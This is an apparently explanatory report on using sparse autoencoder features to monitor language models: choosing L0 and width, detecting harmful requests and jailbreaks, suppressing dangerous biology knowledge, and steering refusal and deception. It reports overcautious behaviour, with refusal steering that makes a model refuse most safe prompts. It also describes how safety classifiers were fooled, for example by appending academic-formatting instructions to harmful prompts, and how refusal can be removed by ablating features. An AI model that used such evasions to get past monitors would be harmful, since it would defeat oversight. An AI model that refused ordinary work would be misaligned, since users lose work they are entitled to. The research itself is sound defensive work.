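A narrow dictionary has features for fewer concepts, so fewer features should fire on each token. *Sparse but Wrong* trained dictionaries with only 25 features on the 50-concept data. Each input contained an average of 11 concepts, of which 7.6 were among the 25 most common. The features were purest when L0 was near 7.6, although hedging still mixed some of the other 25 concepts into them.

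If an auditor compares a narrow and a wide dictionary at the same L0, the L0 may therefore be about right for the narrow one but too low for the wide one. But large dictionaries probably need a smaller increase in L0 than this example suggests, because the extra features in a very wide dictionary are mostly rare. A million additional features that each fire on one token in a million would raise L0 by only 1. The increase could be larger if the extra features instead split common concepts into overlapping pieces.

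### Estimating L0 from the features' directions

Nobody knows how many concepts are present on an average token in a real model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect measure. It is the average absolute cosine between the directions of all pairs of features in a dictionary:

average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If many features have absorbed part of the same concept, their directions become more alike. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular features of length 1 both contain the same third concept with weight 0.3, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the 50-concept experiments, the average cosine between features was lowest at the correct L0 for both the full-width and the 25-feature dictionaries.

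The paper then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 features at many L0 values for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It compared the measure with the F1 scores of 16-feature probes on the more than 100 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. The measure had a clear minimum for the Llama dictionaries but was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 at layer 5 of Gemma. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the probes did best just above that value.

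At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Probe performance there differed only modestly, with F1 scores from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 across L0 values from very low to well over 1,000. A poor choice of L0 therefore doesn't make a dictionary useless for an average concept, though it could matter more for a particular one.

The measure needs no labels, and an auditor can calculate it from a published dictionary with a few lines of code. It is only meaningful for comparing dictionaries of the same type and width from the same layer, because even random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. The paper recommends using it alongside tests on labelled data, mainly to rule out an L0 that is clearly too low. With only two or three dictionaries to compare, an auditor may see a sharp rise at the lowest L0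 but can't locate the minimum.

### What a large sweep found

Karvonen and colleagues tested a much wider range of uses in SAEBench. They compared all seven types of dictionary at each of the three widths, with six L0 targets that double from 20 to 640. They trained every dictionary on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the results.

No L0 was best on all eight scores:

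| Score | What it measures | Effect of raising L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals | Improves |
| Absorption | Whether other features take over cases from a first-letter feature | Improves |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while its language stays French | Improves, even above 400 |
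| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's features harms only the probe for that concept | Improves, even above 400 |
| Label quality | Whether a language model can predict firings from a feature's label | Usually worsens |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can classify labelled texts | Often best at moderate values |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features for gender, for example, corrects a biased classifier of professions | Usually best somewhere between 20 and 200 |
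| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biological knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact | No clear general trend; results depend strongly on the layer |

The researchers suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active feature, which makes the concepts harder to separate. That would explain why scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation are better at a high L0, and it fits the mixing in the artificial data. The researchers recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all the scores.

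Sparse probing is the most relevant of these tests for a monitor, but it gives limited guidance. Its 35 tasks cover topics such as professions, product reviews and programming languages, and the scores differed little between dictionaries. The pattern also had exceptions, as ReLU dictionaries with 65,000 features and an L0 above 200 gave the best result with a single feature. Karvonen and colleagues reported in an earlier round of tests that the best L0 for probing varied considerably between layers, so an auditor who changes layers should test L0 again.

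Comparing dictionaries from different suites can mislead, because a difference could come from their training methods rather than from L0. In an earlier result from the same project, ReLU dictionaries at first appeared to have less absorption than other types, but they had the most after the researchers improved the training method. The original dictionaries had many dead features, which probably explained the apparent advantage.

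### Why better reconstruction doesn't mean better features

Reconstruction improves as L0 increases, regardless of the other scores, so it can't identify the best L0. It also doesn't reliably show which of two dictionaries with the same L0 is better. Below an L0 of 100, Karvonen and colleagues found that BatchTopK dictionaries reconstructed activations best and Matryoshka dictionaries came fifth of the seven types. Yet in the usual range of L0, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight scores. Their additional loss terms discourage absorption but also make it harder to minimise the final reconstruction error.

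*SynthSAEBench* found a similar split in its artificial data. Matching Pursuit dictionaries, which select features one at a time to explain what earlier ones left over, reconstructed the data best, but Matryoshka dictionaries had the best features. The broad pattern remained when the researchers made all the concepts rarer and lowered the dictionaries' L0 in proportion.

### How many features it takes to isolate a concept

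L0 also affects how many features an auditor should combine to detect a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measured how many features had to fire together to pick out a concept most accurately. Its concepts were ten classes of photographs and the five possible star ratings of Yelp reviews, none of which is a safety concept. Among dictionaries of the same width, the number of features rose with L0, with average rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82. Width had no clear effect on the number in TopK dictionaries, but it did in ReLU ones.

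Requiring several features to fire lowers recall most at low L0. At high L0, features fire more broadly, and each additional required feature can remove false alarms. For photographs of tench, a fish, requiring five ReLU features instead of one raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77. But the highest score overall came from a single TopK feature for 12 of the 15 concepts, so needing many features is not a sign of a better dictionary.

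The same paper examined first-letter features in 36 SAEBench dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. As L0 increased, the general letter feature fired on 41%, then 91%, then 99% of the tokens that activated a specific feature. The 41% figure reflects absorption. By the 99% stage, the general feature had also begun to fire on unrelated tokens. A deception feature that fires on every lie at high L0 may likewise have become too broad.

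Experiments on image embeddings also favour a moderate number of active features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* tested TopK dictionaries of 1,024 features, with 8 to 128 active. Features matched labelled bird attributes best with 16 or 32 active, and much worse above 32. For photographs of everyday scenes, the match held steady up to 32 and then worsened. These numbers don't transfer to language models, whose dictionaries are far wider and whose activations may contain more concepts at once.

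### A working rule for published dictionaries

An auditor who can't train a new dictionary should start with the available L0 closest to the range of 100 to 200. This range overlaps with SAEBench's compromise and extends to the value that *Sparse but Wrong* found for 16-feature probes. SAEBench's range is lower partly because it gives weight to labels, which matter less to an auditor testing features on labelled texts. The evidence comes mainly from a few layers of small models, so the range is only a starting point.

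The next step is to test one lower L0 and, if possible, one higher L0 at the same width. In Gemma Scope 2, the auditor would start with an L0 of 150 and then try 50, which falls within Google's recommended range. A dictionary with an L0 of 10 is a last resort for detection, though its features may suggest concepts to look for. In the SAEBench dictionaries, an L0 of 160 is a reasonable start, with 80 and 320 for comparison.

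For each dictionary, the auditor should choose features again and compare recall, false alarms on ordinary texts and false alarms on hard negatives. The hard negatives should include topics that often accompany the concept, because these are the most likely to mix with it. A 16-feature probe is also useful, since it can combine features that each cover part of the concept and give negative weight to those that signal a false alarm.

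Suppose the auditor tests 200 lies, 100 ordinary honest conversations and 100 honest conversations about the assistant's instructions. The table shows how many texts in each group the best feature might flag, using invented figures for two dictionaries of the same width:

| Result | L0 of 50: lies / ordinary / instructions | L0 of 150: lies / ordinary / instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionaries agree | 176 / 2 / 7 | 180 / 3 / 8 |
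| The lower L0 misses lies | 118 / 1 / 5 | 174 / 3 / 8 |
| The lower L0 mixes topics | 170 / 3 / 61 | 172 / 3 / 12 |
| The higher L0 is too broad | 168 / 2 / 9 | 188 / 37 / 58 |
| Both mix topics | 171 / 3 / 60 | 174 / 4 / 57 |

If dictionaries with L0 values between 50 and 150 agree on a concept, L0 probably doesn't matter much for that concept within this range. Agreement between dictionaries with L0 values of 20 and 50 would be less reassuring, because both might be too sparse.

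If the dictionary with the lower L0 misses many lies, more specific features may have absorbed them, or the general feature may have been too weak to fire. The auditor can use the denser dictionary or look for a union of features in the sparser one. If the sparser dictionary instead flags honest conversations about instructions, the denser dictionary is the better choice, because adding features can't remove false alarms.

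If a higher L0 causes too many false alarms, the auditor can return to the sparser dictionary or require several features to fire together. Raising the alarm threshold may also work if the false alarms come from weak activations.

If both dictionaries mix topics, the cause may be hedging, so trying a wider dictionary is more promising than changing L0 again. The auditor should check whether the linear probe makes the same mistakes before attributing them to the dictionaries.

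The audit report should give the test results for every L0 tried, not just the best one. A recall of 88% at an L0 of 150 is stronger evidence if recall was also near 88% at L0s of 80 and 320 than if it was 45% and 52%.

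## Detecting harmful requests and dangerous knowledge

Harmful requests are usually easier to label than lies, so they make a good test of dictionaries on a real safety concept. In a 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, while classifiers using a few dictionary features did worse. Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for features in detecting questions about biological weapons, but a weak baseline may explain part of it.

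### Harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues expected dictionaries to help most with prompts unlike the training examples. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations that separates its training texts, including accidental ones. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer accidental patterns to use. The researchers tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using activations from layer 20.

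The task was to tell whether a user was asking for something harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. A harmful request therefore kept its label inside a successful jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers also put harmful-looking text inside innocuous tasks, such as counting its words. The final test used different sources, jailbreaks and tasks from the training set:

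| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), harmless prompts that sound toxic, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and an adversarial suffix | Two other prompts, known as "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Innocuous tasks | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms |
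| Number of prompts | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. Single features did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes that combined about 20 features fitted the training prompts and worked on similar new ones, but their performance dropped noticeably out of distribution, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

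They suspected that the dictionaries' training text was part of the problem. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the chat model were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, which included none of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe, which matches earlier findings by Kissane and colleagues. The best single feature in a fine-tuned dictionary sometimes performed nearly as well as the probe. For classifiers with several features, fine-tuning helped most at low L0, so an auditor who has only a very sparse dictionary trained on web text should be especially cautious about using it on chats.

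Dictionaries trained from scratch on chats did about as well as fine-tuned ones, and adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning text had no clear effect.

### What the reconstruction loses

To find out whether the dictionaries had discarded information about harmful intent or only spread it over many features, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activations:

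| Dictionaries | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction kept nearly all the information a probe needs, so single features must have failed there because none held enough of it. On unfamiliar prompts, the score fell from about 0.999 to 0.951, or to 0.960 after fine-tuning, even for a probe that could use the whole reconstruction.

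The researchers conclude that the dictionaries discard relevant information. The information may instead survive, while a probe trained on the reconstructed activations learns a pattern that transfers less well to unfamiliar prompts. An auditor could check by training another probe on reconstructions from some of those prompts and testing it on the rest. If this probe succeeded, the information would still be there.

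Fine-tuning closed about half the overall gap but recovered only about a fifth of the loss from reconstruction. Much of its benefit may therefore have come from gathering the concept into fewer features instead of restoring lost information.

A fall of 0.048 in AUROC could make a monitor much less useful. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests. The monitor would then catch about 98% of harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.999, but about 51% with an AUROC of 0.951.

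A drop this steep does occur in practice, though real scores may not follow bell curves. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) applied a direction for harmful intent from the base version of Gemma 3 to the chat version. AUROC fell by only 0.057, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 75% to 18%. The paper recommends always reporting AUROC together with recall at a low false-alarm rate.

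### Why a few features might transfer badly

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is right. The most troubling one for dictionaries is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. Requests can be harmful because they involve violence, fraud or poison, and which requests count as harmful depends partly on the labeler's values. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no small group of features for harmful intent. But a linear probe transfers well to new sources and jailbreaks, which would be surprising if the concept were just vague.

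Alternatively, the model may use suitable concepts that the dictionary has learned badly or missed. The loss from reconstruction fits this explanation, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a badly learned concept in their tests on labelled datasets. In the task about the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, and it didn't fire at all on the French translation of the phrase. A feature for requests about weapons could similarly fire on direct requests but miss the same requests inside a role-play.

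The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so limiting a classifier to a few features wouldn't stop it from using the accidental ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks where probes on eight features had transferred badly. They removed the features with the least relevant labels. AUROC rose by 0.024 on the "living room" task mentioned earlier and by 0.052 on another task, but both gains were much smaller than the original loss. Accidental patterns therefore seem to be only a minor part of the problem, at least on these tasks.

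Better training could help with missing or badly learned features, but it couldn't create a compact feature for a concept that the model doesn't represent compactly. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributes. Partly because of these results, their team made basic SAE research a lower priority, although it still considers SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

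### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues got more encouraging results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024) when separating harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They tested a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, using a million-feature dictionary for Sonnet. They present the work as preliminary.

The researchers gave the features several advantages. They let the classifier choose from the whole dictionary, with a penalty for using too many features. They used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) instead of reading only the last token. They also added biology text to the dictionaries' training data.

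The classifiers learned from prompts that a language model had written. Features had the clearest advantage over raw activations on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. The classifier using features from a dictionary trained on text that was 90% biology had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations. In one example, a student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The output of the classifier using raw activations changed when the question was in text-message spelling, but the one using features correctly classified both versions as harmless.

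On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better, and reading only the last token worked better than max-pooling. Bricken and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may overfit to synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. Adding biology to the dictionary's training text improved the results on every dataset except the human-written one. Since real users write their own prompts, this exception makes it hard to predict whether the gains would carry over to a deployed monitor.

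When the features did worse than raw activations, the researchers could close the gap by also giving the classifier information from the reconstruction error. A classifier that used only the reconstruction error did about as well as either of the others. They suggest this is because the L1 penalty shrinks feature strengths, leaving a little of every feature's direction in the error. If so, finding a concept in the reconstruction error doesn't prove that the dictionary has no feature for it.

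### A fairer comparison for whole prompts

The baseline in these experiments may have been too weak. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Anthropic max-pooled the raw activations as well as the features, taking the highest value of each dimension over all tokens. Max-pooling makes sense for features, which are supposed to have separate meanings, but much less for the dimensions of raw activations, which usually lack them.

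Suppose a concept's strength is the first dimension of an activation minus the second. One token has the activation (3, 0), so its score is 3, and another has (0, 3), so its score is −3. Max-pooling combines them into (3, 3), which scores 0, so the pooled score misses the concept even though the first token clearly contained it.

To make a better baseline, they trained a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations on the tokens, the probe learns two vectors, q and v, and calculates

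score = w₁(x₁ · v) + w₂(x₂ · v) + …

where each weight wₜ is proportional to e^(xₜ · q) and the weights add up to 1. The vector v measures the concept on each token, and q decides how much each token counts.

When the SAE probes used only the last token, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of a random sample of 60 datasets. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either the last token or the whole prompt, with the attention probe as a baseline, the figure fell to 8.7%. So max-pooling helps the SAE probes, but more than half of their apparent wins disappeared when the baselines could also use the whole prompt.

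Anthropic's result may still be right. The bioweapons dataset isn't public, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that it could be one of the minority of datasets on which features do better. Pooling also matters more for some tasks than for others. Smith and colleagues found that it helped only slightly with harmful intent, possibly because the model collects that information on the marker that ends the user's turn. The effect might be different for a request hidden in the middle of a long document.

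### Width and L0 in classification

The choice of dictionary made less difference than the choice between features and a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tried every Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on all 113 of their datasets, using classifiers with different numbers of features. On average, a higher L0 gave better classifiers, and so did more features. Width made almost no difference, though narrower dictionaries were very slightly better.

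This may be consistent with the evidence that individual features become less sensitive as dictionaries get wider, because a classifier that uses many features can combine the ones a concept has been split into. Width should therefore affect the classifier less than it affects a single feature. However, the averages cover topics from news headlines to basketball players, so detection of a particular safety concept could still depend heavily on width.

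An average AUROC can also hide a drop in precision at higher L0. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, as in the first-letter tests, raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tested dictionaries of three widths, from 16,000 to a million features, each at the highest available L0, in conditions where they expected a dictionary to help. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and randomly mislabeled up to half of the examples. Features did not improve the average result in any of these conditions. They often did worse than ordinary probes on eight datasets with changed language, wording or subject matter. For deception, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) likewise found no clear overall gain from features in Gemma 2 27B.

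In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for features. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on tasks that included detecting jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic language. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained a classifier on the whole dictionary. The classifier usually did better than word counts or a probe on the last token.

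Width mattered more in their experiments. They compared dictionaries of 16,000 features with wider ones, which had 65,000 features for the smaller model and 131,000 for the larger models, choosing the dictionary with an L0 closest to 100 each time. Average scores on the safety tasks fell as width increased, with or without pooling. They fell most steeply when the features' actual strengths were kept instead of converted to 0 or 1. One possible reason is that a classifier using all 131,000 features has eight times as many weights to learn from the same examples as one using 16,000. These results give an auditor some reason to start with a narrow dictionary when training a classifier on every feature, but the experiments didn't test the effect of L0.

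The two studies also disagree about whether features beat ordinary activations. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks and from how each study selected features. But their feature-based classifier used every token while the baseline used only the last one, which gave the features the same kind of advantage as in the Anthropic study. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that converting pooled strengths to 0 or 1 made their classifiers worse.

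Even with that advantage, the features did not always outperform ordinary activations. On toxic comments in several languages, they had an F1 score of 0.794 at layer 20 of the base 9B model, against 0.792 for ordinary activations. At layer 9, ordinary activations scored slightly higher, at 0.772 against 0.759. With scores this close, an auditor could reasonably prefer the method that takes less compute or is easier to explain.

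### Suppressing dangerous knowledge

Detecting a dangerous topic may also make it possible to stop the model from using its knowledge of that topic. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* by suppressing biology features in two small Gemma chat models. They measured the effect with WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone develop weapons.

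A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck, so the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the four answers. For Gemma 2B, 172 questions passed. Passing doesn't guarantee knowledge of the biology, because on 39 of these questions the model chose the right answer in every order without seeing the question. In the full set, the longest answer is correct 42% of the time.

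In one example, they used a feature that fires on text about evolution and natural selection. Whenever it fired, they replaced its strength f with a fixed value −c, which changes the activation by

−(f + c) × feature direction

Setting c to 0 switches the feature off. If the feature had a strength of 2, this would remove 2 units of its direction, while setting its strength to −20 would remove 22. Switching the feature off had no noticeable effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model still answered correctly more than 99% of the time. With c at about 20, the model became almost certain of a wrong answer. Performance on unrelated questions didn't fall until c was above 30.

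The large negative value makes this weak evidence that the feature contained the relevant knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues point out that strongly changing a few features can alter behaviour even if a concept is spread over many others. Setting features to zero is a stricter test, because it fully removes a concept only if the researcher has found every feature that represents it.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features might only be detecting biology questions, with any large vector added at that point enough to confuse the model. They kept the original features as detectors but pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen features. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to the model's ordinary predictions than using the original directions. On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the original ones, so at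 least in that model, successful suppression wasn't evidence that the features' directions represented biology.

To remove more knowledge, the researchers chose features that fired often on text about biological weapons but rarely on Wikipedia articles. They suppressed 10, 20 or 50 of these features in a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 features and an L0 of about 59. Suppressing 10 gave the best balance between removing knowledge and preserving the model's predictions on ordinary text.

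They compared suppressing features with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt its activations on dangerous topics. Both methods could lower the score on WMDP-bio by similar amounts. Suppressing features harmed answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but seemed to harm predictions on ordinary web text less.

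Suppressing features also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so they still contain the knowledge. Suppression may be acceptable if a company runs the model on its own servers and users can't turn the suppression off, but it offers no protection if the company releases the weights.

### Unlearning results across dictionaries

Farrell and colleagues suggest that a wider dictionary with more specific features might work better, but they didn't test this. A follow-up, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), also used a dictionary with 16,000 features.

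Karvonen and colleagues turned the method into one of SAEBench's tests and applied it to many dictionaries. They tried 16 combinations of settings on each dictionary, varying how many features to suppress, how strongly to suppress them and how often they could fire on ordinary text. They discarded any combination that reduced accuracy on unrelated questions below 99%. The dictionary's score was the largest reduction in WMDP-bio accuracy among the remaining combinations.

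Layer affected unlearning more consistently than width did. In Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to a million features, unlearning worked best at the earlier layers. At the latest layer tested in each model (layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B), scores were close to zero at every width. The model may have already used the relevant knowledge by then, so changing the features would be too late. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a dictionary lacks features for dangerous biology.

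Classification with a few features showed the opposite pattern and improved at later layers. An auditor who wants to detect dangerous questions and suppress the answers may need a different dictionary for each job.

The comparison between widths could also favour narrow dictionaries, because the test always suppresses 10 or 20 features. A topic that takes ten features in a narrow dictionary might take fifty in a wide one, so the wide dictionary could score low because the test suppressed too few of them. Only one set of questions was suitable, because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the others for unlearning to be measurable.

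### Concerns that nobody has labelled

All of these tasks started with a known concept, so the researchers could collect examples of it and use a method designed to detect it. Peng and colleagues argue that negative results on such tasks don't count against using dictionaries to look for concerns that nobody has labelled, which a probe can't do.

The classification studies contain some evidence for this argument. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other accidental differences before running the final comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same patterns, so the results slightly understate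 how useful the dictionary was.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar problem in their bioweapons data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. The researchers wrote three short requests of this kind and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the 900 new prompts were classified as harmless, whether the classifier used features or raw activations. The researchers also looked for a weakness by examining the most important dimensions of the raw activations. This led them to try adding polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had little effect. In this case, the dictionary helped them find a serious flaw in the raw-activation classifier that they missed when they examined that classifier directly.

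Simpler methods can sometimes reveal the same patterns. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionary features to find that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They later found the same pattern by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens of general text and looking at where its score was highest. They acknowledge that features have an advantage when a dataset contains several accidental patterns, because a probe combines them into one score.

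In another dataset, a single feature from a dictionary of a million helped reveal incorrect labels. The feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled as grammatical. Three language models later judged, by majority vote, that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels. An ordinary probe could also help find suspicious labels, but this result suggests that a feature may be a useful check when an auditor doesn't fully trust the labels for "harmful".

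In all these examples, researchers already had two labelled groups and ranked features by how well they separated them. Finding a concern without labels is harder. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) shows that a method using dictionaries with 16,384 features can detect harmful requests without training on labels. On Llama 3 8B, AUROC stayed between 0.858 and 0.936 as L0 varied by a factor of seven. On the smaller Qwen2 1.5B, it was only 0.643 to 0.762 across the sparsities tested, which the paper attributes to the model's own representations rather than the dictionary. The researchers still knew they were looking for harmful requests and could check the results against labelled examples. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would have to recognise it from the features alone.

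## Detecting and steering refusal, deception and sycophancy

An auditor can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, but refusal, deception and sycophancy are behaviours of the model. A feature labelled "deception" may fire when the input describes a lie, when the model's output is deceptive, or both. Changing the feature may or may not make the model more honest.

### Representing a behaviour and engaging in it

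There are three separate claims someone could make about a deception feature, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature fires on text about deception | Compare texts that discuss lies with similar texts that don't |
| The feature fires when the model deceives | Compare conversations in which the model lies with honest ones on the same subject |
| Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Raise or lower the feature and count the lies |

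A model that accurately summarises a fraud trial represents deception without deceiving anyone. If it tells a customer that a discontinued product is in stock, it may be deceiving them even though its text doesn't mention deception. A feature could also fire on every lie as a by-product of whatever causes the lie, in which case switching it off would change nothing. Steering with a large push along a feature's direction could change what the model says even if the model doesn't use that direction when it lies without steering.

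To separate the first two claims, an auditor can vary the subject of the conversation and the model's honesty independently. Suppose a feature fires on these shares of conversations (the figures are invented):

| Conversation | Model lies | Model tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| About deception | 94% | 91% |
| About something else | 12% | 3% |

The feature hardly distinguishes lies from honest answers when both are about the same subject. But an auditor who compared lies in conversations about deception with honest answers about other things would find it active on 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest answers, and would conclude that it was an excellent lie detector. This mistake is easy to make because a simple way to collect lies is to instruct a model to lie, and the instruction itself is text about deception.

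Most steering experiments with dictionaries have studied refusal, which is easier to recognise in a model's output than lying or flattery.

### The cost of a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They used one TopK dictionary with 24,576 features and an L0 of 32, trained on the model's sixth layer.

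To find candidates, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the features, fewer than 100, that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then held each feature at a strength of 12 while the model answered 250 test questions, and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe prompts. This shows that the feature fired during one refusal and that raising it causes refusals, but not how often it fires when the model refuses other requests.

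The table shows what happened when they held this feature at 10 or 12, and when they instead used a system prompt telling the model to consider safety:

| Measure | Unchanged model | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% | 70% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% | 18% |
| Success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks | 56% | 43% | 33% | 29% |
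| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% | 68% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83% | 70% | 36% | 84% |

Steering did make the model refuse more often, including on harmful requests quite unlike the one used to find the feature. But it also made the model refuse most safe prompts and become much worse at answering ordinary questions. The researchers found no refusals in the knowledge and mathematics tests, so its scores fell because it got more answers wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, it picked option C far more often than any other.

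O'Brien and colleagues held the refusal feature at a fixed strength on every token, which helps explain why unrelated tasks suffered. On a mathematics problem, the feature's normal strength is probably 0, so steering raises it by the full amount even though there is nothing to refuse. In the unlearning experiments, by contrast, Farrell and colleagues changed a feature only where it fired. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when needed, for example when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe.

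Raising a feature that makes the model discuss Western philosophy also did damage, lowering some scores even more than refusal steering did, so the damage wasn't specific to refusal. With the philosophy feature raised, the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, refusal steering also increased refusals and reduced accuracy.

These experiments did not vary width or L0. The researchers suggest that a larger dictionary might contain more specific features and allow more precise steering, and they call for tests of this. Their results therefore apply to one feature in a rather small dictionary, and the damage might have been smaller or larger with another.

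In a separate experiment on Phi-3 Mini, researchers tried to remove refusal instead of adding it. They started with a steering vector for refusal, a direction whose removal makes the model comply, and approximated it with two dictionary features that seemed related to refusals and apologies. Removing the approximation suppressed refusals more effectively than removing the original vector and did not lower the model's MMLU score. This suggests that removing a few features can suppress refusal without much general damage. But the test used only 100 prompts, the results got worse with more or fewer features, and the researchers had searched several groups of dictionaries for the one that worked best. They warned that the result might not be robust.

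### Qwen3: a suitable grid, but no comparison

The Qwen3 suite from He, Wang and colleagues would have allowed a proper test, because it has two widths and two L0 values for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. However, in their refusal experiment they report one feature per model and don't compare the four dictionaries. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the suite has only one width and one L0.

They found features in much the same way as O'Brien and colleagues, using a response that refused to explain how to hack into a computer. They kept the features that fired on at least five tokens of the response, tried steering with each, and selected the most effective. To steer, they added a multiple of the feature's direction to every token except the first.

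In the larger model, steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 69% to 95% on XSTest, a set that includes safe questions with dangerous-sounding words, such as how to kill a Python process. It also raised refusals of the safe questions from 3% to 52%. On WildGuard, refusals rose by 26 percentage points for harmless prompts and 14 for harmful ones. The researchers wanted the model to refuse everything, so they counted refusing a harmless prompt as a success. The results are evidence that the feature affects refusal, but not that it helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

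In their control experiment, they steered the larger model with a random feature, and refusals of harmful XSTest prompts fell from 69% to 2%. The steering probably disrupted the model's behaviour in general, since a feature picked at random is unlikely to be one that suppresses refusal. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so incoherent text would usually count as compliance. If refusals disappear when an auditor amplifies a feature, that alone is poor evidence that the feature is related to refusal.

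As the steering strength increased, refusals of harmful requests first rose and then collapsed to almost zero. A test at only one strength could therefore make the same feature appear to cause refusal, suppress it or have no effect on it.

### Steering against jailbreaks at different L0 values

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, did vary L0. They also found features by looking at what a jailbreak changes, rather than at which features fire during a refusal.

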